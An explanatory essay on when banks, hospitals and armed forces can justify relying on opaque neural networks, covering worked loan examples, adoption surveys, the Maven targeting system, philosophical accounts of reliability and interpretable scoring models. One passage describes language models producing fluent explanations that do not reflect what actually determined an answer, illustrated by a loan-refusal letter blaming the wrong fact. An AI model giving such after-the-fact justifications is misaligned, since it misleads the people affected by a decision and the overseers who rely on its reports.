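# Deciding when to rely on neural networks that no one can fully explain, in finance, medicine and military advice

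## What opaque models are and why banks, hospitals and armed forces use them

An opaque model is a computer program whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings no one can fully explain. Journalists and engineers often call it a black box. Most opaque models in use today are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted using examples, rather than on rules that somebody wrote. A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. One example is the points score that lenders have used for decades, in which the lender subtracts points for a missed payment, adds points for a steady job, and offers a loan to anyone whose total is above a set line.

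Banks now use neural networks to score borrowers, catch fraud and trade. Hospitals use them to read scans, and armed forces use them to pick out targets and plan operations. Relying on a model means acting on its output, which is justified when there are good grounds to expect the output to be right often enough for the purpose. Some of those grounds can come from reading the model if it is readable, but for a neural network they mostly have to come from elsewhere, because of how people make these networks.

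### Training a network on loans

Suppose a lender knows two facts about each past borrower (debts as a share of yearly income, and the number of missed payments in the last two years) and whether that borrower went on to default. A tiny network can use the two facts to forecast default. It first computes two totals, A and B, each a weighted sum of the two facts, and resets any total below zero to zero. It then adds a constant to a weighted sum of A and B, and converts the resulting score *s* into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s), which always gives a value between 0 and 1. The network consists of seven numbers, the six weights and the constant, which are arbitrary at the start.

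| Number | At the start | After one loan |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of debt in A | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Weight of missed payments in A | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Weight of debt in B | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| Weight of missed payments in B | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Weight of A in the score | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Weight of B in the score | −0.40 | −0.37 |
| Constant | −1.00 | −0.93 |

Suppose a borrower has debts at 40% of income and one missed payment. With the starting numbers, A is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.5, B is −0.5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.5, and the score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.8, which gives a 31% chance of default. But this borrower did default, so the forecast was too low. The training program calculates how much a slight change in each of the seven numbers would have improved the forecast, then moves each number a little in the direction that helps. The right-hand column shows the numbers after each has moved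 by a tenth of its calculated slope. With these new numbers, the same borrower has a 35% chance of default. Training repeats this step across all the loans on file until the forecasts stop improving.

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes this kind of training, in which the program gets the right answer with each example, from two others. In one, the program gets only a broad target, such as winning a game of Go. In the other, it gets no feedback and searches for patterns.

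Suppose training stopped after that one loan and the lender printed out the numbers. B is roughly two thirds of the missed payments minus half the debt ratio, and it counts in the borrower's favour. Loan officers have no word for that quantity, and nobody chose it. It came from arbitrary starting numbers and a small correction. Different starting numbers would have produced a different A and B, quite possibly with equally good forecasts. A missed payment also doesn't add a fixed amount, as it would in a points score. For the borrower above, the one missed payment adds about 0.13 to the score. For somebody whose debts are one and a half times their income, it adds 0.30, because B is zero and offsets nothing.

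A person could make up an explanation, such as that late payments are more alarming in people with heavy debts. It might be right, but it would come after the fact. Müller points out that someone who asks why the bank refused them wants reasons that justify the refusal, and a causal history isn't enough. The seven numbers give the full causal history but no justification.

### Where the opacity comes from

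Sometimes a model is opaque simply because its owner withholds the explanation. A bank may tell a rejected applicant only that "the system has decided", even if it could find out the reasons. Müller calls this shallow opacity, and it has little to do with neural networks. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend, is an example. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in treating COMPAS as a black box because it is proprietary, although its documentation indicates that the calculation is simple enough to follow.

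An institution can also lack inside knowledge of a model it relies on, because the model comes from an outside supplier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey of firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance, published in October 2026. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. For the highly material systems, 81% of respondents relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract.

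A network's size can also make it opaque, even if its owner hides nothing. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 116 days to work through a network of ten million weights once, and the networks behind today's chatbots have billions. Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosophers Claus Beisbart and Tim Räz for the point that no human can follow the computations, either in training or in use, within a reasonable time.

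Networks are also opaque because some learned features match no human concept. B is one such feature, and it shows that this problem is separate from size, since anyone can calculate B by hand and still not know what it represents. A large network may contain a very great number of such quantities, each built out of others. Interpretability research, which tries to find out what computations a trained network carries out inside, is largely an effort to name these quantities.

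These kinds of opacity have different remedies. A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy, and better tools may help with a model's size, but neither does much when the model computes a quantity that people have no name for. Müller argues that there is also a "deep opacity" that even experts making their best efforts could not remove. An institution making a decision this year only needs to know that nobody can remove the opacity now.

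A model can also be opaque because the people using it lack expertise, which the sociologist Jenna Burrell lists as a separate source of opacity. The same model may be clear to someone with more training, so a hospital can in principle solve the problem by hiring experts. The problem is still common. Nearly half of the UK financial firms using AI in 2024 had only a "partial understanding" of what they were using, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

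### Four jobs for the same network

How much the opacity matters depends on how the network is used. The lender in the example might use its network only to sort applications by risk, so that staff read the doubtful ones first. The lender might have the network recommend approval or refusal and leave the decision to an officer. It might let the network's decision take effect unless an officer vetoes it. Or it might let the network decide alone, as fraud software does when it blocks a card payment before any employee could see it.

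Advice lapses if the person does nothing, whereas a decision subject to a veto takes effect. Sorting isn't always the most harmless of the four, though it looks that way, because a case at the bottom of the pile may never reach a human.

Medical uses vary in how much they leave to the software. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. LumineticsCore, a US product, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. In a Utah pilot, software renews some routine prescriptions.

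Military systems mostly advise, at least officially. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a standard definition of a decision-support system as a class of algorithms that suggest solutions which a human expert can accept or reject. The staff tasks it lists for such software go well beyond targeting and include generating courses of action, routing forces, allocating supplies and setting priorities for medical care. The best-known system, the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, both sorts and advises. Its image-recognition models mark possible targets in satellite and drone pictures, and another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or guns that could strike a chosen target. Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters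 report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

Financial firms say much the same about their AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In the 2026 survey, 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or start payments, even counting planned deployments.

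### How widely institutions use them

In finance, 86% of the 196 firms in the 2026 survey reported using AI. The regulators' earlier survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found 75%, up from 58% in 2022. Adoption has probably risen since 2024, but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, so the eleven-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much. The results also depend heavily on which firms answer. A UK government department's survey in early 2025 found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports this figure next to the regulators' 75%. Large firms adopt AI first, and the regulators' respondents in 2024 included all the large banks and insurers.

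"AI" in these surveys also covers models that are not opaque. But generative AI, which produces text or images, runs on large neural networks and made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026, so by that count more than half of those systems are opaque. For the classic uses, Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* reports that in 2024, 33% of firms used AI to detect fraud, 20% to detect money laundering, 16% to assess credit risk and 11% for algorithmic trading.

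In medicine, the closest thing to an official count is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a vendor's guide to the list, reports that the update of 4 September 2026 had 1,614 entries, about 76% of them in radiology. It also notes the FDA's caution that the list is "not a comprehensive resource", since it picks up devices whose public summaries use AI-related terms. The list also doesn't show how many hospitals use each device.

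James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September 2026 that the Maven Smart System had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A month later the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven is also spreading beyond targeting into supply chains, force readiness and budgeting data, according to *Cameron Stanley* (2026), ExecutiveGov's profile of the Pentagon's AI chief.

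The best available figures are counts of firms in finance, products in medicine and users in the military. None gives the number of decisions, which is what someone worried about errors would most want to know.

### Why institutions adopt them

Firms in the UK survey rated efficiency, automation and productivity as the greatest benefits, ahead of accuracy. The strongest case for accuracy is probably when a model finds something that people were not looking at. Müller gives an example from intensive care for premature babies, where hospitals used to record the monitors' readings at intervals and throw nearly all the data away. Researchers who ran the continuous stream through a data-analysis system, supervised by medical experts, found early signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared.

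A shortage of people to review images is itself a reason to use these models. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage went unwatched. When software sorts images under these conditions, it comes close to making decisions, because nobody will look at the pictures it passes over.

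Much of the gain in speed comes from more routine work than recognising objects, such as gathering data and moving it between systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said that work now done in one system used to require eight or nine, with people moving detections between them by hand. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

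An army that uses AI to identify targets faster may also attack more of them. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) gives the illustration that human analysts might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, and an AI system fifty in a day. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so some restraint has always come from limited capacity, and that restraint weakens as capacity grows. He presents this as theory and says it still needs empirical study.

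Cost and competition are also reasons to adopt AI. An FCA official cited the roughly £15 billion that financial crime costs the UK each year as a reason for the regulator to invest in its own AI. In banking, newer technology-based firms are ahead of established ones in adoption, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, which gives the established firms an obvious motive to hurry. According to the 2017 memo that set up Project Maven, the project's purpose was to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Fear of rivals is a reason to adopt a model quickly, but it isn't evidence that the model works well.

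### The claim that twenty people replaced two thousand

Using Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell. This comparison appears in nearly every account of Maven, including Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), and CSIS calls it the most striking public measure of the system's gains.

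This claim comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise. The corps achieved the performance in its own series of exercises, Scarlet Dragon, which end with live fire at practice targets. Probasco writes that the corps "has demonstrated" the match, but she doesn't give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate. Her subject was how the Army and its contractors built the system, and she says its details were not appropriate to publish. The measurement therefore comes from the people who ran the programme, and outsiders cannot check it.

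The claim has also changed in the retelling. Probasco compares staff numbers, and two thousand people against twenty is a hundredfold difference. Kahn and colleagues, citing her, instead write that the corps cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100, and they give the twenty people as a further fact. The saving may still be real, and the strike figures from Iran suggest that something large did change. But there is a public figure only for how many targets a small cell can handle, not for how many it gets right.

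Probasco reports that Army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. A US admiral has since said that Maven can generate a thousand recommendations an hour, but people would still have to make the decisions. If twenty people shared a thousand decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Seeing results without seeing reasons

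Soldiers who used Maven in the exercises noticed that one of its algorithms was doing worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Operators have also switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Every institution that relies on an opaque model is in roughly the same position. It can see that results have got worse if somebody is watching and the right answer becomes known in time, but it can't inspect the model beforehand to learn that snow will be a problem.

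Model risk management, the routine by which a bank checks its models before use, has traditionally stressed understanding how inputs lead to outputs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025 said this approach "wasn't tenable or fully effective" for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. They have a point, though they also have an interest in the change because they would otherwise have to explain the models.

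Language models, the networks that produce text, give clear reasons for their answers when asked, which makes them seem less opaque than they are. The same opaque process produces those reasons, and they may not describe what determined the answer. Maven now includes such models, and its users can question them in ordinary English. A CSET report on military decision support warns commanders that language models can mislead by "fabricating justifications".

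Suppose the seven-number lender refuses anyone whose forecast is above 40%, and an applicant has debts of one and a half times income and one missed payment. The network gives 50%, and a language model drafts a letter saying the loan was refused because of a recent missed payment. The explanation is fluent and plausible, and the applicant did miss a payment. But without the missed payment the forecast would have been 43%, and the lender would still have refused. If the debts had been 40% of income instead, the forecast would have been 35% and the applicant would have had the loan. A clerk can catch this mistake by arithmetic when the network has seven numbers, but a bank whose network has millions would need another method.

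## Deciding what would justify relying on an opaque model

A bank or hospital that can't understand how a model works needs another reason to act on its output, or a different model. Some philosophers hold that a good result in a proper test is enough. Others want a wider range of evidence that the model is reliable. Some computer scientists argue that, for serious decisions, institutions should use a model people can understand whenever one performs as well.

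### Medicine already uses treatments that nobody can explain

The philosopher Alex John London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that professionals routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underrate the statistical methods that often outperform them. In 2019 he went further, arguing against any blanket rule that medical models must be explainable. He thought they should be judged on accuracy shown by testing.

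Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet certain how lithium steadies mood. Some treatments with plausible explanations have failed. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it coming back, but trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Engineers can explain why a bridge stands because they know nearly all the causes at work in it, whereas doctors know only some of the causes at work in a patient. In medicine, it is therefore often safer to act on the result of a careful trial than on an explanation.

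London would therefore treat a network much as regulators treat a drug. Regulators would allow it only for specific tasks, after its developers had tested it on several datasets and compared it with usual care in a trial that measured patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. People who summarise him as saying that accuracy is enough tend to leave out these conditions. A test on old records from one hospital wouldn't meet them, though a trial like Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening comes much closer.

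He also points out that preferring simple models can lead to deaths. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and an opaque model catches 88% of the cancers while a readable one catches 86%. The readable model would miss 12 more cancers. London's critics reply that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors understand could still do more good. That is possible, but anyone who claims this about a particular model would need a trial to show it.

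### Why a good record may fall short

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that past success alone can't justify relying on a neural network. The successes of neural networks in general are weak evidence, because nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train one. Duede thinks it also isn't enough for a bank's own network to do well on loans held back from training, because training can produce many networks that score equally well on held-back cases but behave differently in use.

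Suppose the lender from the previous section trains its network ten times from different starting numbers, and all ten versions forecast the held-back loans equally well. Borrowers with heavy debts also tend to miss payments, so some versions rely mostly on debts and others mostly on missed payments. Then the government orders a payment holiday, and for a year nobody's file shows a missed payment. The versions that rely on debts still work, but the others forecast that nearly everyone will repay. The lender couldn't tell from the test scores which kind it had, and if the network has millions of weights, it can't find out by reading them.

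Rare events add to the problem. In many fields, extreme cases turn up far more often than a bell curve would predict, and there are so many possible kinds that even a large test contains only some of them. For example, a test on 10,000 loans from a calm decade contains no banking crisis.

Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but that philosophers still have to work out why, since the usual justifications don't apply. People rely on a mercury thermometer because the physics behind it is well understood, and on an expert because they can presume that the expert followed good practice, but neither is true of a neural network.

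*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes when a model's record is enough to justify relying on it. If the test set is large and the cases in use follow the same pattern as the test cases, the test score is a good estimate of future performance, even if the model is opaque. London and Duede therefore disagree less than they seem to. London wants tests in many settings because he doesn't assume that the pattern will hold, and Duede worries that no one can be sure it will. A bank, for example, can watch for a payment holiday, but not for changes it hasn't thought of.

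### Signs of reliability from outside the model

Computational reliabilism is a theory of when people may believe the output of a program that they can't follow. Its starting point is that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs and not false ones. Since nobody can see that tendency directly, the theory also asks the user to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources of such reasons that the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018. For the lender's network they would look roughly like this:

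- **Checks on the program and its outputs.** The program does the calculation its designers intended, and its forecasts match what happened to loans it was not trained on.
- **Robustness analysis.** A small change, such as £50 more debt or a different set of starting numbers, doesn't swing the forecast.
- **A history of use, including the failures.** Other lenders have used networks like this one, and the bank knows how they fared.
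- **Expert knowledge.** People who understand credit find the model's inputs and behaviour sensible.

None of these items requires looking inside the network. A good score on held-back loans satisfies only part of the first item, so the theory requires much more than a score.

Durán's *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* uses the example of a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos, of which some 730 showed people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted. The network reached an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photo labelled "criminal" than to a randomly chosen one labelled "non-criminal". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with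 the labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorised the photos.

The model passed its technical checks, but Durán says this did not justify believing that someone is a criminal based on their face, because no accepted science connects facial features with crime. In his version of the theory, the scientific practice around a model and its acceptance by the wider community count as signs of reliability, along with technical soundness.

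This gives the right answer about the faces, but if experts can overrule a good score because it doesn't fit what they know, they can also overrule a real discovery. London's example of breast surgery shows how wrong an accepted theory can be. Durán says that no single sign guarantees reliability and that the weight of each depends on the context, but he leaves open what to do when they conflict. His theory therefore doesn't tell a bank whether to rely on a network that scores well but baffles its credit officers. The sensible response is probably to test the network further in new settings, where a false pattern is more likely than a real one to disappear.

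Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and conclude that a doctor is justified in believing a reliable model's result, but not yet in acting on it. For example, a reliable forecast that an operation would extend a patient's life doesn't establish that the patient should have it.

### Who is relying, and how much is at stake

Schmidt and Blatt think the theory should assess how reliably people form beliefs from a computer's output, rather than how reliable the computer is. A computer that is usually right can still leave its user with wrong beliefs. In their example, a police officer steers a rescue robot through a suspected bomb laboratory, and the screen reads "door, 100%". An inexperienced officer may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while one who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Only the second officer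 has a reliable way of forming beliefs from the same output. A bank or hospital therefore needs to know how its staff interpret a model's output as well as the supplier's accuracy figure.

They also argue that how reliable a model must be depends on the moral stakes. Suppose a search by a bomb team costs £10,000 and missing a bomb would do £50 million of damage. Skipping the search on the robot's all-clear makes sense only if the chance that a bomb is still there is below 1 in 5,000. If the officer would only lose a minute because the robot mistook a cupboard for a door, being right nine times in ten is enough. Putting a price on a death is crude, but an institution that sets a threshold does so at least implicitly.

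Most users, and nearly everyone affected by a model, can't assess any of this. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that such people must depend mainly on certification, in which independent bodies check the system and how people use it. They accept that reliability can sometimes replace explanation in sensitive cases, but doubt that it always can.

### Relying on a machine and trusting a person

When a model is certified, the question becomes whether to trust the certifier, and some philosophers think that was the right question all along. They distinguish trust from reliance because only trust can be betrayed. A climber relies on a rope and may trust the friend who checked it. In this sense, we can trust only someone who can be held responsible, which rules out neural networks.

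Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that the usual justification for relying on scientific instruments doesn't cover opaque networks. Scientists often use instruments they don't personally understand. On the usual account, this is acceptable as long as somebody understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it, and the others can trust that person. But nobody understands how an opaque network reaches its results. Koskinen doesn't claim to have a solution.

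Her problem is worse in finance than it may sound. As the previous section reported, most UK financial firms rely on their suppliers' assurances for their most important AI systems. If the system is a neural network, the supplier can take responsibility for it but can't fully explain it either. A partial solution is to ask less of the supplier. It doesn't have to know why the network works, as long as it knows where the network has failed, what kinds of case the network has never been given and how to detect a decline in its performance, and will accept blame for getting these wrong. The signs that reliabilists ask for can supply that knowledge. This doesn't restore the understanding that Koskinen's account requires, but it gives the bank somebody to trust or blame.

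### Whether human experts get an easier test

Loan officers, radiologists and intelligence analysts can't fully explain their judgements, yet institutions rely on them. Huang and Grote describe critics who call a right to explanation a double standard, because it requires more of algorithms than current practice requires of service industries, public policy or even good science.

The charge of a double standard holds against anyone who demands to know a network's whole mechanism, since nobody asks a radiologist which nerve cells fired. London notes that several after-the-fact explanations often fit the same human decision, and that equally qualified doctors may decide differently on the same facts. If a radiologist's account of her own reasoning can be wrong, a hospital that accepts it while rejecting a better-tested network has to explain what value that account has.

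Still, a hospital has grounds for relying on the radiologist that it doesn't have for the network. She passed examinations, and long experience has shown what people who pass them can do. She can say "I've never seen one like this" and ask a colleague. She can lose her licence. Her mistakes are also partly her own, so another radiologist may catch them, whereas a network sold to fifty hospitals makes the same mistake on the same image in all fifty. These differences justify different requirements for the network, such as wider testing and a named person who answers for it, but they don't obviously justify requiring an explanation.

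Huang and Grote distinguish justifying the use of a model from contesting a decision. Experts can supply the evidence to justify a model as a whole, but contesting a decision concerns one person. A woman refused a loan may suspect that her file contains somebody else's debts, and knowing that the model is right 95% of the time doesn't help her find out. Institutions commonly expect a human official to be able to say what was in the file and which facts counted, so expecting the same when a machine decides applies the same standard to both.

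Consistency also requires measuring the error rates of the staff the model is supposed to assist. If London is right about professional overconfidence, many institutions would find they have no such figures, and so can't tell whether the model is an improvement.

### A loan score that a person can read

An institution can avoid most of these questions if a readable model does the job equally well. Rudin (2018) says in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that one often does. Here is an invented score of the kind she recommends, which forecasts default for the same lender.

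| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Debts above half of yearly income | +2 |
| Debts above a full year's income | +1 |
| At least one missed payment in two years | +1 |
| Three or more missed payments in two years | +2 |
| Four or more years in the same job | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |

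The second table uses the same formula as the network, with *s* equal to the total minus three, divided by two. If the bank refuses anyone above 40%, it refuses everyone with three points or more.

A program can find a score like this from past loans. It searches a list of candidate facts for the five facts, and the whole-number points for each, that give the best forecasts. With thirty candidates there are 142,506 ways to choose five. If each fact may carry from −5 to 5 points, excluding zero, there are about 14 billion possible scores. Rounding the weights of an ordinary statistical model to whole numbers is quicker but tends to lose accuracy. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that finds good scores in minutes by setting aside unpromising combinations early.

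Besides being easy to read, a short score gives staff fewer chances to enter wrong data. Rudin observes that COMPAS, a program US courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 facts about each person. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, against 5% of forms with five. Many of those mistakes won't change the outcome, and a bank that takes its data straight from its own records avoids some of them. A short score also makes it easy to add what the model leaves out. If an applicant has just received a large inheritance, the loan officer can see that the score doesn't include it and take it into account.

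### Why many different models fit equally well

An applicant with debts of one and a half times income, one missed payment and five years in the same job scores 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3 points. That means a 50% chance of default, so the bank refuses the loan. Without the missed payment, the chance would have been 38% and the bank would have approved it. The seven-number network also gave this applicant a 50% chance of default, but a bank using it would have refused the loan even without the missed payment. The letter blaming the missed payment was therefore false about the network but would be true about the score.

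Both models could predict the outcomes of past loans equally well, because past loans don't contain enough information to choose between them. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, which limits how accurate any model can be. The facts in a file also overlap, so a model can use one in place of another. Every bank has a limited number of loans on file, so small differences in test results can be luck. Rudin calls the models that perform nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

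Liu and colleagues publish two five-line scores, built from the same data, that estimate the risk that a breast lesion is malignant in women having a biopsy. Their AUCs on the test cases are nearly equal, at 0.853 and 0.859. For a 62-year-old woman with an oval lesion whose edge is neither smooth nor spiky, the first score subtracts 2 points for the oval shape and adds 3 for being over 60, for a total of 1, or a 42% risk. The second doesn't count oval shape and adds 1 point for being over 45 and 3 for being over 60, for a total of 4, or a 58% risk. A doctor can see that the scores disagree because of the oval shape and the extra age line, and can decide which of them makes medical sense. If two neural networks disagreed in the same way, the doctor could not see what caused the difference.

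Duede's objection and Rudin's proposal both start from the fact that many different models can perform equally well. Duede worries that an opaque model may be the wrong one of these. Rudin argues that such a large and varied set probably contains at least one readable model, so it is worth looking for one. She offers this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, not as a proof, and a very large set could still contain no simple model.

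She draws two policy proposals from it. The stronger would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version of her rule, in which the user has to prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. It is hard to see how anyone could prove that when there are billions of possible scores with only five lines. Her weaker proposal is that whoever introduces an opaque model should report how well readable methods did on the same task. A bank could do this in a few weeks, and the report would show what it gained by using the opaque model.

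### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

The best-known evidence comes from a lending contest that the US credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018 on its own real dataset. According to Rudin, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model of default and explain it afterwards, but her team entered a readable model and won a prize. She reports that readable and opaque models performed equally well on the data. In its announcement, FICO described the task as building models that were both accurate and explainable, and said the winners showed that complex algorithms can be explained. The top prize went to the team whose explanations were most useful to a data scientist, so winning it wasn't a measure of accuracy.

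Rudin was a contestant, but anyone can check her team's explanation for the tie. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) points out that each of the 23 facts in the FICO data already means something to a person. People had done the hard work of deciding what to measure before any program saw the data. According to the paper, most methods perform almost alike in such cases.

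She also cites COMPAS. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules based on age, sex and past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS. That is a good argument against paying for COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so the comparison provides little evidence about neural networks.

Later comparisons by other researchers mostly support her on data in tables. Much of this work uses a readable model called an explainable boosting machine (EBM). For each fact, it learns a curve showing how many points each value adds, and for some pairs of facts it also learns a small grid. It then adds up the points to make its forecast. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) gives the EBM a score of 0.8430, a neural network 0.8432 and the best opaque model 0.8440. The EBM also processed 88,413 people in a tenth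 of a second, while the most accurate opaque model needed about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) found an average AUC over 24 real datasets of 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9094 for the best opaque method, which adds together many small decision trees. In 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque model would put 14 more in the right order. The study's own, more compact readable models were 0.6 to 1.4 points behind, which is up to 140 pairs in 10,000. The EBM is readable in that anyone can look up each curve and add the results, but its complexity averaged 2,278 by the study's count, too much to hold in one's head like a five-line score. So a bank that wants a model its officers can remember may have to give up a little accuracy, while one that only needs to trace each decision probably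 gives up almost none.

In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM ranked above XGBoost, a leading opaque method, on a set of problems with numerical answers. However, *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a neural network built to have readable parts beat standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, which implies that those models were less accurate than they could have been. The researchers were testing their own method, and such comparisons often favour the method being introduced. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, and EBMs and one other family did clearly best on problems with numerical answers. A supplier who tests its network against a weak readable model will find a gap in accuracy that a better readable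 model might close.

None of this carries over to images. A loan file has a column for missed payments, but a scan is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, none of which means anything alone. The model has to build its own features, and people have no names for them. Rudin's answer is to use networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with stored examples, such as the head and throat of a particular species of sparrow. She says these networks come close to the accuracy of the opaque ones from which she and her colleagues derived them. The user can see which example each part resembled, but the network learned its measure of resemblance in the usual way, so the decisive step is still opaque. Text is harder still, because a points score cannot summarise an intelligence report or draft a letter.

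Rudin's rule therefore applies with most force to lending, where readable models nearly match opaque ones, and with little to radiology and drone footage.

### What a readable model reveals about asthma

The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues reported a case in which the most accurate model, a neural network, would have been dangerous to use. They were predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and the network had learned from the data that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them.

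Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of ordinary pneumonia patients die. Of those who also have asthma, 15% would die on an ordinary ward, but only 5% do because they go to intensive care. A model trained on these patients' records would predict a lower risk of death for those with asthma. If a hospital then used the model to choose whom to send home, it would send home the patients with asthma, who most need care.

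In a points score, the mistake would appear as the line "asthma: −1", and any chest doctor would object to it. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change. Deleting the line doesn't fully fix the mistake, because other facts, such as an inhaler prescription, can also indicate asthma.

London reads the case differently. He thinks the network correctly predicted who dies given the care that hospitals now provide, which was all the records could show, and that the mistake was using it to predict who would die without that care. He concludes that hospitals should test a model for the exact decision they want it to make. That is good advice, but an ordinary test wouldn't have caught this error. The patients with asthma in the test data had also been to intensive care, so the network's forecasts for them would have been accurate. Reading the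 model would have revealed the error without the harm to patients that a trial acting on its forecasts would have caused.

Reading a model won't catch every error. The doctor catches "asthma: −1" because she already knows that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but she would probably accept an equally false line that sounded right. Where no readable model exists, as with scans, doctors can't make this check.

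### When unexplained judgement deserves reliance

Psychologists have studied a similar problem, the expert who is sure of an answer but can't say why. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuition served them well. In 2009 they published a joint account of when to rely on such experts. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues the expert notices predict what happens next, and the expert needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, and long-range political forecasting meets neither. They also found that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, which is a reason to be wary of a model that reports 100% confidence.

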